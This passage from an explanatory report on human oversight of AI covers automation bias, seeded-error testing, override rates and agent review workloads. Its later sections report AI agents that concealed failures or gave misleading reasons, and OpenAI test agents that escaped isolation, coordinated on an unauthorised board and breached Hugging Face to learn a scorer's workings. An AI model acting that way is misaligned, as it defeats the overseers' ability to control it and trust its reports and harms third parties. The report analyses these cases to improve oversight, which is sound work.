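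Frequent warnings also lead to alert fatigue, in which people stop responding to alerts because most are unnecessary. If the benefits software displays a warning on all 1,000 recommendations, 950 of the warnings concern correct output. After a few days, the caseworker may dismiss each one without reading it. Limiting the warnings to the 100 doubtful claims would be much better, but 70 of them would still be false alarms.

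Warnings can annoy people, and they can also mislead them, as incorrect alerts did in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment. People can rely too much on alerts, just as they can on other automated output.

### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing puts a step in the caseworker's way that is meant to make her think, whereas she can ignore a warning. Buçinca and colleagues tested three such steps on 199 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

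The participants saw pictures of meals. They had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that had a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the main source of carbohydrates correctly in 75% of the questions and suggested replacements with explanations.

Some participants worked without the AI, and some saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. The forcing designs required participants to click a button to see the suggestion, give their own answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. Each person used two of the experiment's designs.

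| | No AI | Advice and explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people who had to stop and think found the right ingredient more than three times as often as people who saw the advice immediately. They still did much worse than people without AI, recovering a little under half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. The three ways of making people stop and think did not differ significantly, so the simple delay may have worked about as well as asking people to answer first.

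Over all questions, however, forcing made almost no difference (57% against 56%). Since the AI was wrong in a quarter of the questions, people must have lost roughly as many correct answers on the other three quarters as they gained on that quarter. The averages imply that when the advice was good, people found the right ingredient in about 72% of cases if the advice appeared immediately and about 67% with forcing. Vasconcelos and colleagues likewise report that forcing reduced reliance on both wrong and correct advice in this experiment.

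This matters more for an accurate system. If the same changes occurred in the benefits office, caseworkers would catch about ten more of the 50 wrong recommendations but overturn about 48 more of the 950 correct ones. The calculation is rough because it uses rounded averages, and the increase in rejected good advice could be partly due to chance. Caseworkers also know more about benefits than the participants knew about carbohydrates. Still, a step that does as much good as harm when a system is wrong a quarter of the time could easily do more harm than good when it is wrong a twentieth of the time.

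The office might still think that preventing ten wrongful rejections is worth paying 48 claims that it should have refused.

User satisfaction would be a poor way to choose between oversight interfaces, because the more participants liked or trusted a design, the worse they did when the AI's advice was wrong. They rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex than the simpler ones, at 2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale. They also liked and trusted the forcing designs slightly less on average, but these differences were not significant.

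Romeo and Conti report that participants found forcing more mentally demanding, but participants in the experiment rated the task about equally difficult with forcing (2.84) and without it (2.86). They apparently objected more to the system's complexity than to the thinking it required.

Forcing did not help everyone equally. Buçinca and colleagues compared participants who enjoyed demanding mental work with those who did not. Both groups became better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but only those who enjoyed such work improved significantly at the complete task, which included choosing the best replacement. Participants finished in about 15 minutes, so the experiment does not show whether people would still use a 30-second delay to think after a year.

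### Judging before the advice appears

Asking for the caseworker's judgement before showing her the system's output suits casework well, because she has to form a view of the claim anyway. She would read the file, record her decision and then compare it with the system's output. If the two differed, she would look at the file again.

Several studies support showing people the AI's advice only after they have formed their own judgment. In an experiment by Agudo and colleagues, described by Romeo and Conti, participants assessed a defendant's guilt. Those who saw the AI's assessment before forming their own were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. Agudo and colleagues therefore propose that people make the decisions and AI provide a second opinion that alerts them to possible errors.

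Cabitza and colleagues found more mixed results with radiologists and cardiologists. Showing the AI's advice first improved diagnostic accuracy but increased the influence of wrong advice. When doctors judged first, some stuck to their original answer after the AI disagreed, and some trusted the AI too much after it agreed with them. A caseworker whose first decision matches a wrong recommendation may consider the case settled, even though both could be based on the same outdated tax record.

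In a study of 40 people, Cao and colleagues found that the AI's suggestion had more influence when people had less time for the final decision, and that a longer period of observation beforehand encouraged them to trust their own judgement. An office that asks staff for a judgement before showing them the AI's advice may therefore lose part of the benefit if it gives them only ten seconds for the final decision.

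There is less evidence on how order matters with language models. In *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023) had 50 American physicians answer questions about a patient with chest pain, then reconsider after advice from GPT-4. Since everyone answered first, the study could not compare that order with the reverse. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* instead tested a system that made suggestions while physicians were still questioning the patient, and reports a sign of over-reliance.

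Second opinions may work less well when errors are rare. A trial registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva summarises earlier experiments in which people judged patterns of coloured shapes as "bad" or "not bad" with AI as a second reader. They did better with AI than without it when half of the patterns were bad, but their performance fell significantly when bad patterns were uncommon. Judging coloured shapes is very different from casework, but the traffic-light trial's result may not carry over to an office either, because half of the recommendations in that trial contained errors, compared with one in 20 in the benefits example.

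If the caseworker has to assess every claim before seeing the recommendation, the software saves her little time. She would at least keep practising the skills that Bainbridge feared operators would lose. But if she has 80 files to finish, she may enter "reject" as her first judgement each time and rely on the recommendation to correct her mistakes. The log would still record that she had judged first.

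### Sending doubtful cases to people

Routing uses a confidence score to decide which cases a person sees. The benefits system might process 900 claims itself and send the 100 doubtful ones to caseworkers. They could then spend ten times as long on each claim and would find an error in three out of ten instead of one in 20. The higher share of errors might also help them stay attentive.

Routing limits how many errors caseworkers can correct, though. If 20 of the 50 errors are among the 900 claims that the system handles alone, even perfect caseworkers can correct only 30. Routing could still be better than a superficial review of every claim. Caseworkers who catch 80% of the errors in the 100 doubtful files correct 24, whereas caseworkers who review all 1,000 claims but catch only 40% of the errors correct 20.

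The comparison depends almost entirely on how well the system can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. If only ten of the errors were in the doubtful group, caseworkers who caught 80% of them would correct eight. The missed errors would also tend to resemble each other, because they would come from cases in which the system gave a wrong answer with high confidence. For example, if the software always treats old tax records as reliable, no caseworker would review claims from people who have recently lost their jobs.

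Romeo and Conti describe no experiment on routing, so its benefits in this comparison are hypothetical. Routing also departs from AESIA's usual advice that a person should validate each action of a high-risk system. An office that adopted routing would need to keep reviewing a random sample of the claims the system handled alone to find out what errors it was missing.

### Override and stop controls

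Override and stop controls give people causal power but do not help them find errors. Romeo and Conti's review contains no test of stop controls, and the argument for them is practical. If an update breaks the income check, the supervisor needs to be able to halt rejections before the letters go out.

People also have to be willing to press the stop button. If stopping the software stops all payments, the supervisor may hesitate for hours because claimants need the money. A better control would suspend only rejections, keep existing payments going, and send new claims to caseworkers who can still assess them by hand.

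Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that override rights must work in practice as well as on paper. Overturning a recommendation should take the caseworker about as much effort as approving it. Requiring a reason can be useful, but the software could ask for one sentence whether the caseworker approves or overturns the recommendation, so that agreeing is not always the quickest way to close the file.

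### Smooth products and later mistakes

Most of these features slow people down, and organisations often buy AI to speed them up. A 30-second delay on each of 1,000 claims a month adds up to more than eight hours. The lost time shows up immediately in the office's productivity figures, but a prevented error may not be recorded anywhere, because a claimant who receives the right payment has no reason to appeal.

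Spatola reports that formats designed for immediate efficiency, especially those that give direct answers instead of helping people deliberate, led people to rely on the system more over time. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors.

This result fits the attention account of automation bias and suggests that a fast interface could look safer in a short pilot than it is. Spatola reports it in an opinion article without sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is better evidence that reliance can build up than of how quickly that happens. He recommends testing whether users can detect failures after repeated exposure.

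Providers have a commercial reason to avoid features that slow users down. A manager watching a sales demonstration will see the delay before each recommendation but probably not the error it prevents six months later. Staff who try two products may also prefer the one that makes them feel more confident. Buçinca and colleagues found a correlation between liking a design and missing its errors, so this preference could lead the office to choose the worse product.

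Liability gives providers the opposite incentive, to add the excessive warnings that Laux and Ruschemeier worry about. A provider can satisfy both its lawyers and its sales staff with a permanent banner saying that the output may be wrong. The banner shows that the provider warned users, and it doesn't slow them down because they don't have to respond to it.

### Which features have evidence behind them?

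An inspector could tick off any of these features on a checklist. The evidence that they help people catch more errors varies widely.

| Feature | What a checklist can confirm | Evidence of more errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Override and stop controls | The controls work | None from experiments; they let people act on errors already found |
| General warning | The text appears | Mixed, with more checking in one hiring experiment |
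| Explanation | Every output has one | Usually weak; better when checking it is much easier than doing the task |
| Confidence score alone | A number appears | No significant gain in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment |
| Accuracy reminder with traffic light | Both appear on the screen | Promising but indirect: higher diagnostic scores in one preprint |
| Routing | Doubtful cases reach a person | None from experiments; depends on how well the system detects its own errors |
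| Cognitive forcing | Users cannot skip the step | The clearest gain, 27% against 8%, but in a short task with laypeople |
| Judging before seeing advice | The software records a first judgement | Less agreement with wrong advice in some studies; mixed effects among doctors |

The system should include override and stop controls, even though they do not help people detect errors. When choosing between products, the office should give little weight to general warnings and standard explanations. It should give more weight to whether the software lets people compare source documents quickly and can require them to make their own judgement before seeing the AI's output.

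The slower steps need not apply to every claim. The provider's instructions identify irregular incomes as a weak point, so the software could ask caseworkers to judge those claims before seeing the recommendation, and show it immediately for the rest. If 100 claims a month involve irregular incomes and each first judgement adds five minutes, the office would spend just over eight hours a month on this step, about the same as a 30-second delay on all 1,000 claims.

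## How can anyone show that an oversight arrangement works?

Suppose the benefits office has trained its caseworkers on faulty files and bought software that prompts them for their own judgement on irregular incomes before showing a recommendation. Some evidence supports both choices, but it comes from other people doing other tasks. The office still has to find out whether its own caseworkers catch its system's errors.

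### A checklist or a test

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check an oversight arrangement. One is a checklist, in which an auditor turns the requirements of Article 14 into items to tick, for example that the overseer knows about the tendency to trust AI too much, has had adequate training and has a stop button. This is quick, and the auditor can use the same list everywhere. But the office could tick all three boxes while its caseworkers missed every wrong rejection. Adding items, such as the overseer's skills or the length of a shift, doesn't solve this, and the list could grow without end.

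The alternative is to test oversight empirically. Overseers work with the system for a set time, and researchers record whether they detect wrong outputs and correctly override them. This measures what the law is meant to achieve, but it costs much more. Designing the study and interpreting its results requires expertise, and the results from one office may not hold in another. It is also unclear when to repeat the test, such as after a software update or a change of staff.

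Langer and colleagues suggest combining a checklist with a test, and running the test only where the checklist gives no clear answer. That would save money, but the most worrying case, in which the checklist looks perfect and the caseworkers still miss the errors, would go untested. It would be better to decide when to test by how much harm a missed error could do.

They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if the organisation justifies it afterwards as the best possible. An office can guard against this by writing down the result it needs before testing. Their paper sets out a position and doesn't try either method.

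### Errors caught and errors added

A test has to measure two rates. The hit rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the overseer catches. The false override rate is the share of its correct outputs that the overseer overturns.

Suppose the benefits system recommends 10,000 rejections, of which 200 (2%) are wrong. Assume also that overturning a wrong rejection always produces a right decision and overturning a right one always produces a mistake.

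| Hit rate | False override rate | Errors missed | Errors added | Total wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No oversight | No oversight | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 50% | 1% | 100 | 98 | 198 |
| 60% | 1% | 80 | 98 | 178 |
| 60% | 3% | 80 | 294 | 374 |

With a hit rate of 50% and a false override rate of 1%, having people read all 10,000 files leaves the office with 198 wrong decisions, two fewer than with no oversight. If better training raises the hit rate to 60%, the total falls to 178. But if a prominent warning raises the hit rate to 60% and the false override rate to 3%, the total is 374, almost twice as many as with no oversight, because reviewers wrongly override 294 of the 9,800 correct outputs.

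Oversight reduces the total harm only if:

error rate × hit rate × cost of a missed error > correct rate × false override rate × cost of a wrongful override

If the two mistakes are equally harmful and 2% of outputs are wrong, the hit rate must be more than 49 times the false override rate for oversight to help. If 20% of outputs were wrong, it would only have to be more than four times as high. Oversight can therefore help less as the system improves, even if the caseworkers are just as careful.

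The two mistakes rarely do equal harm. A missed error may leave a claimant unable to pay the rent, while a wrongful override means that the state pays someone who isn't entitled to the money. Suppose the office counts a wrongful override as one unit of harm and a missed error as five. The arrangement with the warning then prevents 120 errors, or 600 units of harm, and adds 294, so it is better than no oversight. But it is worse than the arrangement before the warning, which prevented 500 units and added 98. The warning prevents 20 more errors but leads to 196 more wrongful overrides, so it is worth having only if a missed error is almost ten times as bad as a wrongful override.

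But if a wrongful override did twice as much harm as a missed error, as it might with insulin doses, the arrangement with a 50% hit rate would prevent 100 units of harm and add 196. The doctors would then do less harm by never overriding the system.

These cost ratios can't be derived from the data, so the office has to decide how many undeserved payments it would accept to prevent one wrongful rejection, and it should do so before it sees the results. The calculation also leaves out the caseworkers' salaries. It overstates the benefit of oversight where people can replace one wrong answer with another, as the radiologists could when they rejected a wrong rating. In such cases the test has to count correct final decisions as well as overrides.

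### Noticing an error and being willing to override

Two caseworkers who are equally good at spotting errors can have different hit rates. If one overturns a recommendation at the slightest doubt and the other only when she is sure, the first will catch more errors but also overturn more correct recommendations.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses signal detection theory to distinguish between these abilities and habits. Sensitivity is how well a person can detect errors. Response bias is how readily the person reports an error, given the evidence they perceive. A general warning may change only the response bias. Putting the tax record next to the latest payslip should increase sensitivity, because it helps the caseworker tell right outputs from wrong ones.

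The standard measure of sensitivity, d′ ("d prime"), converts the hit rate and the false override rate into positions on a bell curve and subtracts the second from the first. In the worked example, a 50% hit rate with 1% false overrides gives a d′ of 2.33. Training that raises the hit rate to 60% without adding false overrides increases it to 2.58. With the warning, d′ is only 2.13. The warned caseworkers caught more errors because they overturned more outputs, right and wrong alike, and they had become slightly worse at telling the two apart. If their sensitivity had stayed the same, a false override rate of 3% would have come with a hit rate of about 67%. The formula assumes that the evidence for right and wrong outputs follows two bell curves of equal width, which may be only roughly true of benefit claims.

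Knowing which of the two is at fault helps an office choose a remedy. Gaube and colleagues also treat monitoring as signal detection, which depends on whether the relevant information is available, whether the overseer notices it and whether she interprets it correctly. A caseworker may miss an error because the payslip isn't in the file, because it is on page 31, or because she reads it and assumes that the tax record is more reliable. Each cause needs a different remedy. If she recognises the error but lets it pass because her manager dislikes overrides, a better screen won't help.

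Whether a cautious or a bold response bias is appropriate depends on how bad the office considers each kind of mistake. An office that considers a missed error ten times as bad as a wrongful override should want its caseworkers to override on weaker evidence than an office that considers the two equally bad.

### Planting known errors

To calculate a hit rate, the office has to know which outputs were wrong. It could have experts recheck a random sample of files from scratch, but if 2% of outputs are wrong, they would have to recheck about 4,800 files to find 96 errors. It takes less work to place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases and test whether caseworkers catch them.

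Airport baggage screening is the usual precedent. Software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, and the screener is supposed to report it. The software then reveals that the weapon was artificial and records whether the screener caught it. A miss endangers nobody because the weapon isn't really in the bag.

About 96 seeded errors are enough to estimate a hit rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number comes from a standard formula:

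1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 96

Halving the margin to five points takes four times as many errors. To find out reliably whether a new screen has raised the hit rate from 50% to 60%, the office would need almost 400 errors with the old screen and the same number with the new one. A caseworker who catches five out of ten seeded errors could have a true hit rate of anything from about 20% to 80%, so the office can learn little about one person from such a test. The formula also treats every error as independent, so 96 errors are not enough if a few caseworkers review most of them.

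The office can find the false override rate, which seeded errors don't measure, by having experts review every override. In the first arrangement, they would read 198 files and find 98 mistaken overrides and 100 correct ones. If the caseworkers also caught half of the seeded errors, they probably caught about half of the real errors too, so about another 100 got through. This estimate holds only if the seeded errors are as hard to spot as real ones, so the office should copy them from successful appeals rather than invent them. The seeded errors should also include omissions, since the engineering students in Bahner and colleagues' experiment who learned to watch for missed faults still accepted wrong diagnoses.

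Planting errors in live decisions carries risks that airports mostly avoid. If the office alters the recommendation on a real claim and the caseworker misses the error, the office could wrongly reject the claim. For this reason, AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments. Files from invented claimants are safer, but they take up time, and staff may learn to recognise them.

The test can also change what it measures. Adding 96 errors to 10,000 outputs raises the share of wrong ones from 2% to almost 3%, which may make caseworkers more alert. Bainbridge also feared that operators would stop trusting a system that was made to fail artificially often. And if managers use the scores to discipline people, caseworkers will have a reason to overturn anything doubtful. That would raise their hit rate, but they would also reject more correct recommendations.

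A reasonable compromise is to put copies of closed cases in the ordinary queue and have the software stop any decision on them from going out. The office would tell staff that it does this, but not when. Caseworkers would still spend time on claims already decided, which may be hard to defend in an office with a backlog.

### The Polish override rate

The share of recommendations that staff override doesn't show how many of those overrides were right, although an office that wants to avoid this expense may cite it because it already has the figure.

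Poland's system for sorting job seekers shows how hard it is to interpret a real override rate. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the system built a profile of each person from 24 pieces of information, and early statistics suggested that clerks overrode just under one in 100 results.

On its own, that figure is compatible with excellent oversight. If the system put 100 people out of 10,000 in the wrong group and the clerks corrected all of them, they would override 1% of its decisions. But if it put 2,000 people in the wrong group and the clerks corrected 100, the override rate would be the same, even though they had corrected only 5% of the errors.

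The clerks' heavy workloads and the managers who discouraged overrides make the favourable reading hard to believe. AlgorithmWatch reports that in an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres considered the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the profiling ineffective and warned that it could lead to discrimination. According to an Austrian Academy of Sciences seminar announcement, a study by Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska found evidence that frontline staff relied too much on the algorithm. This suggests that clerks left many profiles in place that they should have overridden, but nobody knows how many, because there was no agreed correct profile for each job seeker.

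The log may also have missed some of the clerks' influence. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) describes some clerks who treated the computer as the final decision-maker, others who used the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and others who adjusted it to what the job seeker wanted. In the interview, the clerk had to match the job seeker's answer about the main obstacle to finding work with one of 22 options. A clerk who picked an option to get a different profile would have changed the outcome, but the log would still have recorded that she agreed with the system.

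Override rates are useful for noticing change. If an office's rate falls from 2% to 0.2% within a month, someone should find out whether the system has improved or the caseworkers have stopped reading its output.

### People with AI against the better of the two

Even if the hit rate is high, the office may not need both the caseworker and the system, because one of them might do better alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together.

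People with AI did better than people without it (g = 0.64, where g is again the difference in standard deviations), but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = -0.23, 95% confidence interval -0.39 to -0.07). The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = -0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks. In judging whether hotel reviews were fake, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and people with the AI 69%. Adding people to the AI raised the number of errors from 27 in every 100 to 31. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and people with the AI 90%, so adding people cut the errors from 27 to 10. Vaccaro and colleagues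 suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. This hypothesis fits the results and gives some support to Bainbridge's objection to asking people to check a machine that does the job better than they do.

These averages don't settle whether to have an overseer. In most of the experiments, people made decisions with advice, which is somewhat different from looking for a system's failures, and many of the experiments used members of the public. Average accuracy also gives every error the same weight. An overseer who lowers accuracy by four points may still be worth having if she stops the few errors that would do the most damage, just as the conclusion in the benefits example changed because some errors were more harmful than others.

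Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the comparison for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = -0.35, 95% confidence interval -0.52 to -0.18). This confidence interval overlaps with the earlier one, so the result doesn't show that the problem has got worse.

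Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The rest can show that AI helps people, but not that people improve on the AI, which is an overseer's job. The 2026 analysis also found larger gains over people working alone when the AI gave explanations, whereas the 2024 review found no significant effect of explanations. People might make such gains by following good advice more often, so the gains don't show that explanations help people catch errors.

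The 2026 figures warrant some caution because AI agents searched for the studies, selected them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had a second AI agent check more. They call their own checks a sanity check and ask for larger independent audits.

The benefits office should therefore test three arrangements on the same files: caseworkers alone, the system alone, and both together. If the system alone makes fewer and less serious mistakes than the combination, the office has to change how its caseworkers use the system, perhaps by giving them only the kinds of claim they judge better than the system does.

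### When nobody agrees on the right answer

All these measurements require someone to know the right answer. Whether a set of decisions was fair is often not a question of fact, unlike whether a claimant's income was below the limit. Langer and colleagues (2024) therefore argue that measuring how well overseers detect unfairness first requires choosing a standard of fairness.

Laux and Ruschemeier repeat their own example about hiring. A provider promises that its system will select every group at a rate of at least 80% of the most successful group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system invites four men and three women to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the provider's rule. The employer may still consider the selection fair, and with so few candidates, inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal.

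If the overseer lets the selection stand, she has missed an error by the provider's standard but not by the employer's. EU non-discrimination law sets no simple number for deciding between these standards. As Laux and Ruschemeier explain, it has so far relied less on statistics than on context and judges' intuition, and an overseer who is supposed to protect fundamental rights would have to follow the law rather than the provider's threshold. In court proceedings, where some AI systems also count as high-risk, no correct answer exists independently of the procedure, so the result can be judged only through another procedure, such as an appeal.

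An organisation can still test for some kinds of unfairness without agreeing on who deserved the job. It can give overseers two applications that differ only in the applicant's name and see whether they override the system more often for one than the other. A consistent difference would be a problem by almost any standard. This test can't detect a rule that is unfair to everyone equally, or one that harms a group through other features, such as gaps in employment.

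For harder judgements, several experts could assess the seeded cases independently, and the test could use only the cases on which they agree. That would give a usable hit rate for clear unfairness, but it would not measure how well overseers handle disputed cases, where their judgement may matter most.

### Proving automation bias in court

A rejected claimant who goes to court has a harder task than an office that tests its staff in advance, because she has only one decision and has to show why it went wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a single decision will rarely be enough to prove automation bias, because establishing a psychological bias usually takes many observations.

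Goddard and colleagues' 26% increase shows why it is hard to prove that wrong advice caused a particular mistake. If wrong advice raises clinicians' mistakes from 20 to 25 in 100 cases, about 20 of the 25 would probably have happened anyway. A court that looks at one of the 25 can't tell whether the advice caused it, and the person who made it may not know either.

The parties could try to re-enact the decision with other caseworkers, but Laux and Ruschemeier expect this to cost too much in most cases. Standardised tests for automation bias might one day be cheaper. However, Laux and Ruschemeier point out that psychologists still dispute how well a similar tool, the Implicit Association Test for unconscious social biases, predicts behaviour.

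That leaves expert testimony. A psychologist could examine what the office told its caseworkers about automation bias, and look in the logs for signs that they weren't paying attention. If the time stamps show that a caseworker approved a 40-page file after eight seconds, she can't have read it. This is good evidence that she didn't check the recommendation, but it doesn't prove that she would have decided differently if she had.

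Regular tests would give both sides better evidence. If the office's own records showed that its caseworkers caught only 10% of seeded errors involving old tax data, a claimant rejected because of an old tax record could argue that the arrangement was defective, without having to prove what one caseworker was thinking. An office with good results could use them in its defence. But some offices might avoid testing for fear of such a lawsuit, unless a regulator requires it.

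## What can an overseer do when an AI agent acts on its own?

Seeded errors, override logs and time stamps are most useful when a caseworker sees a recommendation before anything happens to the claimant. An AI agent may act before she sees one. It carries out a task by taking a series of actions itself, using tools such as a database, a web browser or an email account. Suppose the benefits office replaces its software with an agent that fetches tax records, writes to claimants, updates files and starts or stops payments.

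An AI agent's mistakes can take effect before anyone sees them, and the effects are sometimes permanent. If an agent wrongly stops a benefit payment on the first of the month, a caseworker can restore it on the tenth, but by then the claimant may have missed the rent.

Harm can also come from a sequence of steps that each look acceptable. For example, the agent writes to a claimant's registered address to ask for recent payslips, records two weeks later that no reply has arrived, and closes the claim for lack of evidence. A caseworker who checked these actions one at a time could reasonably approve all three. She would discover the problem only if she looked through the whole file and found the claimant's letter reporting a change of address.

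### Two reviewers and 5,000 actions

Suppose the agent handles 500 claims a day and takes ten actions on each, for a total of 5,000 actions. If two caseworkers can each spend six hours a day on review and each action takes a minute to check, they can check 720 actions, or about 14%.

If 50 of the 5,000 actions are harmful and the caseworkers choose which ones to review at random, they will see about seven harmful ones. With a hit rate of 50%, they will catch three or four. The office might truthfully say that its reviewers catch half of the harmful actions they look at, but they catch only about 7% of all the harmful actions.

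To check every action, the office would need 14 reviewers, or two who spend less than nine seconds on each. It also has to decide whether the agent waits for approval before acting. If it waits, the agent can take only 720 actions a day, and the office loses most of the speed it gained by using the agent. If it doesn't, the caseworkers are reviewing actions the agent has already taken.

Overseers can do better by choosing what to check. If 600 of the day's actions stop a payment or close a claim, two people can check all of those in ten hours of combined work, at one minute each, and spend their remaining two hours on a sample of the rest. But one minute is probably too short to find the letter about the new address.

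### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, was designed to ask its user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of these permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

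Like the override rate in Poland, this figure alone doesn't prove that people are careless. If only five of 1,000 commands are dangerous, even a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of them. Anthropic says that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. They may pay more attention to a plan because it is easier to understand than a single command. But they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as having changed their minds about what they want.

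To test whether people notice danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Anthropic's automated check, a classifier that reviews each action before it runs, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full comparison.

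| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

A human reviewer would have added almost nothing to the automated check. The check alone caught 937 dangerous commands (89.0%), and adding the tester would have raised that to 943 (89.6%), because testers caught only 5% of the 116 it missed. People might look harder, though, if they saw only a few commands a day.

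The testers also got worse during a session, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds of such decisions a day.

But the testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistake would not have harmed them. A developer whose own customer database was at risk might have been more careful. Anthropic also sells the product and says that automatic approval increases users' output. Most importantly, it doesn't report how many safe commands the testers and the check would have blocked. At one customer, about 10% of sessions included a block, so the check lets most work through, but that figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were justified.

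Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own settings and an AI model graded the harm.

Many users had already stopped reviewing commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips approval prompts, and nearly half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that in practice let the agent run almost any command. In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for individual and team subscriptions. The agent now returns to manual approval only after the check has blocked it three times in a row or 20 times in a session. Anthropic still advises people to review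 high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### The case against current agent design

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that results like these follow from how companies build and use agents. While trying to finish her own task, the user must also approve the agent's actions, judge whether each step is safe and foresee what it might lead to. To do this she must keep track of the agent's plan, its earlier actions, its tools and any messages it exchanges with other agents. This information appears faster than she can read it.

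The record may also mislead her. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasons that did not reflect what drove their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. Developers who oversee coding agents tend to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. The high rejection rate for plans in Claude Code is only partly reassuring, because an agent can depart from a plan its user has studied carefully.

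The paper applies Bainbridge's argument about lost skills to people who delegate work to an agent, and also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents on users' reactions. If a tired user approves a confident summary without checking it, her approval may count as a success, and further training may favour summaries that are easy to approve.

This position paper reports no experiment. The loop is plausible, and other research has found that people prefer models that agree with them, but Mitchell and colleagues present no case in which developers observed the whole cycle.

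The proposed remedies involve both developers and deployers. Developers should specify what an agent may do without approval and make it stop for explicit verification before a consequential step. An agent could also complete a logical unit of work and then show all its changes together. At important moments, the interface could use a form of cognitive forcing by asking the user what assumption her approval rests on.

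Deployers should schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks and have them regularly work without AI. They should choose reviewers who do not benefit when the agent's work is approved, and remove output targets that discourage scrutiny. They could also plant known errors and watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge staff performance.

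Reviewing each claim as a whole would suit the benefits office. A caseworker who saw all ten actions on a claim at once could notice that the agent had closed it after one unanswered letter. At five minutes per claim, the two reviewers could check only 144 of the 500 claims, or 29%, but they could now see harmful sequences of actions in the claims they checked.

Some of the other remedies would also take up the caseworkers' limited time. Checking the 600 consequential actions at one minute each takes 10 hours. If caseworkers also spent 30 seconds per action answering a question about their own reasoning, the total would rise to 15 hours, and they have only 12. An office that wants caseworkers to think more about each decision has to let the agent make fewer consequential decisions or hire more people.

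Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they learned how far to trust search engines. They argue that an agent takes actions a person has to authorise while the plan is still running, whereas a search engine returns results for her to evaluate. They also expect agents to change faster than people can adapt. They partly accept the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but better logs do not reduce the hours an overseer has to work.

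### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet.

They got around both restrictions. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research investigated the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The investigators concluded that the main aim was to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

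Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Removing these tasks beforehand might have helped more than any later supervision, although OpenAI had not intended to include impossible tasks.

The same report shows that people noticed parts of the problem weeks before the attack.

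| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and instances of forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no pause at this point |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
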